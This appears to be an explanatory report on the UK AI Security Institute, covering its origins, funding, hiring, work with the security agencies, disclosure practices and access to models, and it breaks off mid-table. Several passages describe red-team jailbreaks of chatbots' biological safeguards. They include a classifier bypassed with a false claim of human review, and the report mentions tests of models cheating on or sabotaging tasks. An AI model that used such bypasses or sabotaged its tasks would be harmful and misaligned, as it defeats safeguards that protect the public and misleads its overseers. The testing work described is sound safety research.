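# The UK AI Security Institute as a government model for testing frontier AI

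## What the institute is and what the May 2026 profile reported

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its researchers look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for weaknesses in the protections that developers build around their models. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and made it a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry then in charge of AI policy. The New York Times profile *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) described its work as a blueprint for other governments.

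AISI tests AI models but does not regulate them. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament at the start, said the institute would run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. It would not decide on regulation, declare any system "safe" or be responsible for a company's decision to release one. Ministers set it the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, which is a narrower aim than keeping the public safe. A few months later, techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade body, likewise told its members that test results would serve as early warnings and that developers would still decide whether to release their systems.

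### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce whose first purpose was largely economic. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce (a foundation model is a large model, trained on huge amounts of data, that has many uses). The UK government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about productivity, public services and "sovereign" British capability. It discusses safety mainly as something needed for public trust, and therefore for wide use.

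The New York Times account starts a month later, on 24 May 2023, when Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) says they discussed risks from disinformation to "existential threats", and that the three executives agreed to work with the taskforce. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, cited in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised the visitors by turning from polite talk about the economy to the dangers of AI. He got each of them to promise the government access to new models before release, which gave the taskforce something to test.

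Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), he wrote that DSIT, with roughly 1,500 civil servants, then employed only one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to join. By September the taskforce had its new name and a narrower mission of building a team to evaluate risks from the most advanced models. Hogarth called it a start-up inside government, but it followed ordinary departmental rules. DSIT's top official accounted for its spending, and the department's ministers answered to Parliament for it.

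Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, announced the institute at the Royal Society on 26 October. The profile dates the announcement to the Bletchley Park summit, which took place a week later. He argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The government would test AI in the meantime but would not "rush to regulate" it, because he did not see how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

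The UK government launched the institute at Bletchley on 2 November, as announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Hogarth stayed on as chair. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the new body took over safety research and evaluation, while DSIT kept the work of finding public-sector uses and building national AI capability. DSIT therefore kept most of the economic purpose set out in April 2023.

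### The change of name in 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* sets out the change, which brought a new criminal misuse team working jointly with the Home Office and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. The change also narrowed the institute's remit, as it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

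In the founding paper, DSIT had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate, along with privacy harms and effects on democracy. Ten days after bias was removed from the remit, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science. He wrote that other DSIT programmes were dealing with bias and that the change brought AISI "into line with public expectations". He kept one risk that does not depend on hostile states or criminals, which is that models might cause harm when no person is directing them. He had also instructed the institute to test models from any source, including open ones.

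In *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Say quoted a long protest from Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that works on the social effects of data and AI. Birtwhistle saw a pivot away from safety, just after Britain had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and was "deeply concerned" that bias had been dropped from the institute's remit. He called the narrower focus "out of step with what the public wants and expects". Kyle had claimed the reverse, and neither offered figures. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the defence partnership, which AI Now saw as a turn towards the use of frontier AI by the military and the security services. Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, saying that the laboratory's scientists help AISI to assess what models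 can do in sciences that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

Kyle said that the institute's work would stay the same after the renaming, and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the beginning. Most of the evidence supports them. The 2023 taskforce already had the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's public list of its posts, has no title about bias from before the renaming. The institute also kept studying social questions afterwards, and the same list includes a study of chatbots and voters from September 2025 and one on productivity at work from February 2026. Birtwhistle's complaint is still valid, because ministers had promised work on bias that AISI had hardly begun in public and would now not do.

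### Who is in charge now

Between July and September 2026, Britain got a new prime minister, AISI got a new director, and the ministry that housed the institute ceased to exist. At the time of the profile, Keir Starmer was prime minister and Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was interim director. Beaumont had succeeded the founding director, Oliver Ilott. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Ilott had moved up to a senior AI post in DSIT.

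Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, and his government abolished DSIT. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026), the government split DSIT's duties between an enlarged business department and the culture department, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The AI Security Institute's website still describes it as a directorate of DSIT.

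In August, Beaumont returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete was the new director and Nate Burnikell the chief strategy officer. The institute now describes both as its directors, most recently when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November.

Both had done related work before, although the headline refers to "new executives". De Zoete advised the prime minister on AI until July 2024 and led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer whom the New York Times reporters interviewed, has also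 changed roles. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (23 September 2026) states that Leung is also security adviser to the government's current AI Taskforce.

### What a test can ask

AISI's testers ask two different questions about a model, and the answers are easy to confuse.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something, such as find a flaw in software or move through a company's network. Because the testers want to know the upper limit of what the model can do, they usually weaken or switch off its refusals. They may also run it as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser.

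In a safeguard evaluation, testers try to get forbidden answers from a model with its protections left on. These include the training that leads the model to refuse harmful requests, the filters on questions and answers, and the developer's monitoring of users. A group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before others do is called a red team, and an input that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

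The profile includes a clear example of each. The reporters watched a red team extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot that had at first refused, which is a failure of safeguards. They also reported a finding about capability, that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. These laboratory results don't show whether the anthrax instructions would work, or whether an ordinary customer could get the same help with a network attack.

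Serious harm requires both a capable model and a failure of its safeguards. If a model cannot provide useful information about pathogens, bypassing its refusals matters little. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, the risk depends almost entirely on capability, because users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Timing also matters, because a developer can repair a filter after release but cannot remove an ability from a model that people have already downloaded.

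The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes some of its testing methods. For hacking, the researchers had built more than 80 automated tests, rising in difficulty to roughly the level of a cybersecurity expert. These tests are quick to run, which suits pre-deployment testing (before the developer releases the model), but they often understate what a model can do. So specialists in cybersecurity and AI also work with the model by hand, which the institute calls expert probing. The researchers also want to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. That requires experiments in which some people have a model and others have only the internet.

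The agenda also describes a simple test of refusals. AISI and other government bodies wrote questions asking for help with crime, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. The researchers reworded the questions many times, sent them to a range of models, and had another language model sort the replies into refusals, insubstantial answers and substantial ones. A high share of substantial answers points to poor refusal training. A low share is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers asked each question only once, as plain text. Only a red team can find out whether a refusal survives an hour of determined effort.

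That limit also applies to capability tests. One success shows that a model can do something or that a safeguard can fail, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers lacked time, skill or computing power. DSIT conceded in 2023 that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or assure anyone that its safeguards work. The institute therefore has good reason to refuse to call a model safe.

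More recently, AISI has published tests of how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them, such as whether they cheat on a task or sabotage it. A model can have the skill to sabotage a task and never use it, so these results need to be read separately from tests of capability.

### The claims in the profile

The New York Times published its profile of AISI on 24 May 2026. Five of the profile's claims are relevant to whether AISI is a model worth copying, and some are easier to check than others.

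The May 2026 profile reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. The headcount looks low, since the institute's website reports over 100 technical staff alone and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* refers to growth to "hundreds of staff". The reporters did not say what period the £360 million total covers, and they compared it with a single year's budget, about $10 million, for the American counterpart.

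The profile's boldest claim is that AISI's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A single exception would refute it, though "major" is open to interpretation. The reporters saw one break-in themselves but did not name the chatbot. Xander Davies's red team had also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. For much of the rest, the reporters relied on the institute's word, and the institute keeps a lot of its research private. The claim is plausible but less new than it sounds, because DSIT had already written in the founding paper that the safeguards of 2023 could not stop determined people from misusing AI systems. A government would learn more from how long a break-in takes, and whether that time is growing, than from the fact that one succeeded.

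As evidence that the institute is a blueprint for other governments, the reporters cited rules under consideration in Washington that had "some similarities" to the British approach, and similar institutes in seven countries, from Canada to Singapore. Their best example is Australia, where Leung met government leaders in 2025 and the country opened its own centre the next year. In the other cases, resemblance is weak evidence of copying. The American institute, for example, dates from the same time as the British one, as TIME noted.

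The last claim, that AISI has no regulatory power, matches what ministers have said since 2023. The reporters added that AISI's researchers get no information about how companies train their top models. In January 2025, TIME's correspondent wrote that AISI had yet to prove that its testing could make AI systems safer, partly because it often disclosed neither its results nor what companies did about them. Davies partly answered this criticism when he told the New York Times reporters that the companies try to fix what his team finds and then "report something back to us".

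## Money, hiring and pay

### What the £360 million covers

The £360 million in the profile, given without dates, is almost certainly a total for several years. The most likely period is from the first taskforce grant in 2023 to March 2030, because two official sums for those years add up to £340 million.

The AI Foundation Model Taskforce had £100 million, which ministers still called "initial" when they appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it in June 2023 (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). The Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury fixed departments' budgets for several years, provided £240 million for the institute. DSIT's annual report and accounts for 2025 to 2026 (DSIT, 2026) includes this money in a research budget of £58.5 billion for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Civil Service World's *Spending Review*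 lists the same £240 million as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, so adding it to the £2 billion would count it twice.

The missing £20 million may have paid for work in 2024–25 or 2025–26. The figure is rough, since some of the 2023 money may have gone to the economic work that DSIT kept. AISI's annual spending is harder to establish because DSIT's table of its main areas of spending has no line for the institute. AISI's £240 million is about 0.4% of the department's four-year research budget.

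The New York Times profile converts the £360 million to about $480 million, a rate of about $1.33 to the pound. That sum covers multiple years, while the $10 million for the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers one, so the 48-to-1 ratio between them overstates the gap in annual spending. The table below divides the British money by the number of years, using the same exchange rate.

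| British money | Per year | In dollars | Multiple of CAISI's $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile's total, misread as one year | £360m | $480m | 48 |
| Profile's total ÷ 7 years (2023–24 to 2029–30) | £51m | $69m | 7 |
| Spending Review money: £240m ÷ 4 years | £60m | $80m | 8 |
| Spending Review money plus £120m added in October 2026, ÷ 4 years | £90m | $120m | 12 |

The third row gives the fairest comparison for the time of the profile, because it uses an official sum with known dates. By that measure, AISI's yearly budget was about eight times CAISI's. The £60 million is an average, so the true figure for 2026–27 could be higher or lower.

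The last row reflects a later package of AI measures, which the government published on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the package included an additional £120 million for AISI. The row assumes that AISI will spend the new money by March 2030. £240 million and £120 million also add up to the profile's £360 million, but this is a coincidence, because the profile appeared five months before the package.

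The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moves responsibility for AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, and the budget will presumably move too.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

Below the senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year. The New York Times reported that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. AISI reaches £145,000 within civil service pay by adding an allowance to the base salary. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement with a deadline in September 2026, splits the top salary into a base of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The level below has the same base and a smaller allowance, and the lowest level starts at £65,000 in total. The government pays a pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on the base. At the top level that is about £21,600 a year, compared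 with £42,000 if it applied to the full salary.

AISI could afford to pay more than this, but not as much as the companies. If 200 people earned the maximum, salaries and pensions would cost about £33 million a year, a little over half of the £60 million average. Paying just 100 researchers $2 million each would cost $200 million, two and a half times the institute's yearly budget before the October increase.

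Leaders' pay shows the same pressure. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for two people to run it as equals. *Director AISI* offered between £100,000 and £162,500 to lead policy, national security and operations, while *Chief Research Officer* offered at least £230,000 to lead the science.

Slow hiring was another obstacle. The civil service normally fills jobs by choosing the best candidate in a fair and open competition, but AI researchers are used to starting work a week after applying. In 2024, AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. Departments use these exemptions to hire people with rare skills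 for a fixed period.

The Commission tried out "Class Approvals" with AISI. These let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition for agreed types of job, provided the candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. After AISI reported on how it had used the permission, the Commission raised the limit and offered the approach to other organisations.

Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said that it had done this without "lowering standards". The Commission was judging its own scheme, and she didn't say how many people had been hired or how many weeks had been saved. As one safeguard, the government publishes every exempted appointment at Pay Band 2 and above, but that is a senior grade, so the list probably leaves out most of the researchers. AISI also still advertises jobs in the ordinary way. Applicants for the red team job could expect up to six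 stages, from a first assessment to an interview with the institute's leaders.

AISI says it can also hire researchers of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but that its other staff must meet the usual civil service requirements. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, is American. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there.

Some staff describe their time at the AI Security Institute as a government "tour of duty". In an earlier advertisement, *Research Director*, the institute asked for at least 12 months and said it might accept a secondment, in which a person works there on loan from another employer. Its June 2026 advertisements gave non-binding expected stays of one year for the chief research officer and three years for the director. Short stays make the pay cut easier to accept, because a researcher gives up a year or two of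 high earnings rather than a career's worth. They also mean the institute has to keep replacing people who know how its tests work.

The work itself may be the institute's strongest attraction for recruits. In its red team advertisement, AISI promises ample computing power for experiments, freedom to publish and no pressure to build products. It also promises access to several companies' models before release, which employees of any one of those companies would not normally have. If the companies stopped sharing their models, AISI would find it harder to recruit staff as well as to test models.

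Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that AISI has drawn top technical talent into government despite the lower salaries. Their evidence is the Commission's own article, but the growth in staff supports the claim better.

### How many people work there

Published staff numbers range from 30 to "hundreds" because the sources count different people at different times. According to the AI Security Institute's timeline, 23 new researchers joined between October 2023 and February 2024, and the technical team had passed 30 by May 2024. DSIT's annual report, published in July 2026, gives a figure of over 100 technical staff. A June 2026 advertisement for a director puts the whole organisation at about 200, including policy, operations and national security staff.

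The profile's "roughly 100 employees" therefore appears to count only technical staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's "hundreds" somewhat overstates a total of 200. AISI's own timeline page still gives the lowest number, "over 30 technical staff", which dates from 2024. By the more reliable figures, the technical team more than tripled in about two years.

### Grants to outside researchers

AISI also funds outside research. In October 2024 it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 for work on systemic safety, which means protecting institutions and infrastructure from harm that AI might cause. It announced 20 recipients the following April, so the awards total at most £4 million. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund under the institute, for research on misuse and on keeping critical systems from failing.

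The Alignment Project, launched in 2025, is much larger. It funds research into making AI systems behave as people want them to. The UK government said it launched the project because today's methods of control would probably not be enough for more capable systems. The project opened with £15 million, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. By June 2026, AISI was advertising awards totalling over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world, an average of roughly £450,000 per team.

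Only part of the £27 million is AISI's money, so subtracting the full sum from its budget would be wrong. The other backers include Canada's AI safety institute, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against going further in this direction, because becoming a research funder would overstretch the technical staff, whom they regard as AISI's most critical asset. AISI is already a research funder to some extent, with more than 60 teams to choose and follow. But the project also brings in partners' money, and the 100 or so researchers busy testing models could hardly do the work of 60 extra teams. The staff time the grants take up matters more here than the sums involved.

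### Are the testers too close to the companies?

AISI's job advertisements present its former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a reason to join, but a sceptic would worry about these ties. Such staff may go easy on old colleagues, agree with their former company about which risks matter, or still own shares in it. Those who joined AISI for only a year or two may also hope to work for the same companies again afterwards.

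Ian Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic when he became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. He agreed from the start to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the terms. He sold his stakes in Anthropic and two other AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera, and also his stake in Faculty, which the rules did not require him to sell. He kept his stake in Stability AI, which was within the taskforce's scope, under an arrangement that prevents him from profiting from it.

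The agreement set the sale price at what the shares were worth in June 2023, whatever they were worth on the day of the sale. Hogarth therefore could not profit from anything that happened after he took the job, including anything he did in it. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and the New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much. Hogarth's stake would have grown by less, because issuing new shares to raise money dilutes existing ones. He told the newspaper that the choice had been "expensive" but right.

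The chair remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital fund, on condition that he stay out of its decisions about companies within AISI's scope. He also must not share what he learns as chair with his outside businesses, or take part in government purchases from companies in which he has a financial interest. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether he keeps these promises than whether he sold his shares.

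The Hogarth agreement does not cover later jobs, which have produced the most awkward cases. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic. Acoba, the committee that advised on former ministers' new jobs, attached conditions, including a limit on the role, and noted in its *Advice letter* that its advice was not an endorsement. In 2026 Matt Clifford, who had helped build the taskforce, took a job with Anthropic while chairing ARIA. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest", and in September Clifford gave up the ARIA post, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Neither man was testing models for AISI when he joined Anthropic,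 but both cases show how easily people can move from British AI policy to the companies concerned.

The main reply to the sceptics is that few other people could do the work. DSIT employed only one frontier AI researcher in 2023, and most people who know how to build or break frontier models learned it at the companies or hope to work there. A second reply is that AISI's staff do report findings that embarrass their former employers. They say every leading model has major safety gaps, which testers protecting their friends would be unlikely to say. AISI also cannot grant or refuse licences, so a company would gain less from a friendly tester there than from a friendly regulator.

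These replies answer the charge of old loyalties better than the worry about future jobs. A tester who hopes to be hired by a company has good reason to find flaws, since that shows skill, but less reason to criticise the company in public or to advise ministers to restrict it. The short stays that help AISI recruit make this problem worse. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review, requested by ministers, of the rules on jobs people take after leaving government. The review covers senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers, which probably leaves out most of the people who test the models.

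## Work with the security agencies and what stays unpublished

AISI has close ties to the British intelligence agencies, which supply some of its staff. These ties give it knowledge that a private testing group would struggle to get. To test whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack, researchers need to know which attacks would do the most damage and what holds attackers back today, and much of that information is secret.

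The AI Security Institute's research agenda describes how this knowledge is used to design tests. Its researchers work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that protects British computer systems, and with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a government-backed research programme. They identify ways in which AI could cause serious harm, define the skills a model would need for each, and estimate how much expertise a person would need to get the model to use those skills. The institute then builds tests for them.

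The companies say this expertise helps them. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic credits governments with deep knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). But Anthropic has reasons to speak well of a government partner, and outsiders cannot see how the tests would differ without secret advice.

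In an interview by Powell in *Securing the age of AI*, Kate, the NCSC's technical director for the security of AI research, said that AISI is largely responsible for the government's safety testing. The NCSC joins in where the work overlaps with its own, mainly on models with hacking skills and on how well safeguards hold. She added that test environments always differ from real operations, so organisations should design their systems to limit the damage when something fails.

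AISI's findings also reach ministers quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from general release because of its hacking skills. Soon afterwards Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, cited AISI's understanding of frontier models and the NCSC's guidance in an open letter to business leaders, Computer Weekly reported. AISI's tests made the government's advice more urgent but added little to its content. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, the government recommended the same steps as for traditional attacks, such as getting a basic security certificate and signing up for the NCSC's warnings.

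### Finding and reporting flaws with the NCSC

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces an article that the institute and the NCSC wrote together in spring 2026. They argued that defenders could use AI to strengthen systems, investigate threats and automate their response.

Government teams then tried this on their own software. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which specialists from AISI and the NCSC helped departments search the government's public code for flaws. One team used a chain of six AI agents, each challenging the work of the one before, and a person then checked the results. Over a month, nine organisations made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on using AI models, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The departments already knew about some of the weaknesses.

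One flaw affected a repository behind an important digital service. An outsider could have posted a specially written comment there to run their own code on the machine that handled updates. The departments fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

The project gave AISI a chance to see whether skills measured in a laboratory were useful on real systems. Because the code was public, an outside group could have run the same searches, although it would have had more trouble getting departments to act on the results. The planned second phase will include private code, where being inside government matters much more.

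AISI and the NCSC have also advised companies on how to handle reports of flaws in AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they welcomed new programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that reward outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. They advised companies to fix known weaknesses first, then define what counts as a success and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that such a programme does not in itself make a model safer. Professional Security reported that the advice drew on the NCSC's guidance for ordinary software and on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

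This was only advice, and nearly a year later Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

### Crime and child abuse images

AISI's criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, the police and national security staff. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* states that criminals already use AI for hacking and impersonation scams. The team looks for crimes that a model helps with much more than the internet or the dark web already does. In its 2025 agenda, AISI also planned to study criminals' prompts with developers and the police, and to share its results to help the police set priorities.

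Work on child sexual abuse images shows more clearly what a government body can do. British law banned creating such images in all circumstances, so developers and charities could not legally test whether a model would produce them. The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that most companies therefore relied on indirect and imperfect methods.

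AISI says it helped shape a change in the law on testing whether AI models can generate child abuse images. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* sets out a plan for ministers to authorise developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. The foundation received 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2025, up from 199 the year before. The measure became law on 29 April 2026 as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (UK government, 2026). AISI also agreed to help the Home Office design the conditions for testing, including ways to stop the images from leaking and to protect researchers' wellbeing.

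In December 2025, AISI and Thorn, a child safety organisation, published a protocol for companies that build AI models or host them for others to download. It covers prevention during development, and monitoring and access limits afterwards. Testing alone would not stop the misuse of open-weight models.

### From a test to its readers

In May 2025 AISI's red team began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail what happened to the findings.

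AISI shared its findings with OpenAI first, in meetings about once a week. AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again. This continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, how it enforced its rules, and how it trained its classifiers, which are models that scan conversations for harmful content. One set of flaws had let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters.

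By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and they set off many warnings while developing them. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready, but it had switched off such bans for AISI. This let the testers find weaknesses that would have been much harder for an ordinary criminal to reach.

The public heard about this work in September 2025. OpenAI described the kinds of flaws and repairs but did not explain how to carry out the attacks. The AI Security Institute's own note, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is only a few paragraphs long and directs readers to the companies' posts. The public therefore had to rely mainly on the companies that had been tested to learn what the institute had found.

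Anthropic gave more detail about one attack, in which a false note saying that a person had already reviewed some text could get that text past an early version of a classifier. Anthropic then fixed the flaw. But its post credits the attacks to "government red-teamers" from Britain and the United States together, so readers cannot tell which ones AISI found.

Even less is public about what the security agencies receive. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that AISI had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet from the same month, names national security partners among those who use the findings. Neither document specifies which findings go only to the agencies, but those findings presumably include details of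 weapons tests that AISI would never publish.

In its report on the anthrax demonstration, The New York Times described how the red team used an algorithm to send the chatbot thousands of automated prompts, but agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. Publishing the name would have told attackers where to try the method. Withholding it also spared the company embarrassment and left customers unable to find out whether they use that chatbot or whether its maker has fixed the flaw. The same article names OpenAI's newest chatbot as the source of the hacking tips, so the decision may have depended on how dangerous the information was.

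### What AISI publishes

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it would keep its methods confidential, to stop anyone from manipulating the tests, and publish "a select portion" of its results. It would withhold companies' confidential information and material that was sensitive or affected national security. The 2025 agenda also leaves out details of AISI's work on "dual-use science", meaning research with both beneficial and harmful applications.

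AISI publishes a lot, but much more about hacking than about biological or chemical weapons. Its public list of posts includes evaluations of named models, beginning in 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 it published tests of the hacking skills of Mythos, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and the Mythos findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. No post title from 2025 or 2026 names a general-purpose model together with biology or chemistry.

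The list also includes research papers, such as a study in the journal *Science* of persuasion by chatbots. One paper from February 2026 introduces an automated way of jailbreaking the best-defended systems, so AISI publishes at least some methods of attack.

AISI's free software includes Inspect, a program released in 2024 for running evaluations, and Transect, a newer tool for following what an agent did during a test. Other researchers can use and examine these tools even when they cannot see AISI's private test questions. AISI has also published reports on a 2026 incident in its own testing, which involved outsiders and would have been hard to keep secret.

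### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI published the first overview of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems and concentrates on models released between 2022 and October 2025. Most of the data come from AISI's own tests, which include questions that software can mark, long written tasks, simulated computer networks, red-team attacks and experiments with human volunteers.

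Researchers usually gave each model ten attempts at every task, so three successes meant a score of 30%. They averaged the scores across tasks. To estimate the standard error of that average, they divided the standard deviation of the task scores, which measures how widely the scores vary, by the square root of the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, for example, the standard error would be 4 points. This calculation treats the tasks as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if many of them depend on the same skill.

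Many of the graphs show the best score any model had reached by each date, so their lines can never fall and they track only the leading models. AISI dated models by their first release even when it had tested a later version, which can make early models look too capable and progress look smaller than it was. It also often lacked the access needed to retrain models and did not give them as much computing power as they could use, so its results may understate what they can do.

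AISI's graphs of its test results do not name the models or their developers. AISI says it wanted to show general trends, not compare companies. It reports that an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading model's biological safeguards and over seven hours to break another's, but it does not identify either model. AISI says it withholds the methods of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse.

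AISI said that it aimed to publish regular editions. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 does not show a second one.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Outsiders cannot repeat a test without the questions, the model's name and the version AISI used. They also have trouble comparing AISI's results with those of other governments. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the lack of common methods between AISI and its American counterpart. If two institutes disagree about a model and neither publishes its questions, outsiders cannot tell whether the disagreement comes from the model or from the tests.

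The case for secrecy is strongest for information about weapons, because instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous long after a company has fixed the chatbot that gave them. Keeping test questions private also makes sense, since developers could train a model on published ones, even by accident, and its scores would then overstate its skill.

The case for keeping safeguard flaws unpublished weakens once a company has fixed them. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the software maker and publish it after it is fixed. AISI and the NCSC used that practice as the starting point for their advice to AI companies, and AISI could apply it to more of its own findings. It would need exceptions for open-weight models and for attacks that also work on other models.

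The Trends Report does not name the models it discusses, which is harder to defend. Naming a weakly protected model could direct attackers to it, but that risk largely disappears once the developer has fixed or withdrawn the model. AISI found that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them. Publishing the names after a delay would give companies a reason to make that effort and let customers choose better-protected models. AISI may worry that companies would then share less with it, since they give it access voluntarily.

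## How the institute gets models to test

AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to share it. The institute has no legal power to compel a company, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and giving it that power would take new legislation. The promises Sunak won from three chief executives in May 2023 had no legal force either. Still, AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, according to its list of posts. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would test models together and share access to them.

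### What each company shares

AISI's arrangements with the four main companies differ a lot, and outsiders know some of them only from short announcements.

| Company | What the arrangement covers | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Repeated testing of models and safeguards at several stages of development | Yes, since at least November 2024 |
| OpenAI | Testing of models, and continuing attacks on biological safeguards from May 2025 | Yes, since at least December 2024 |
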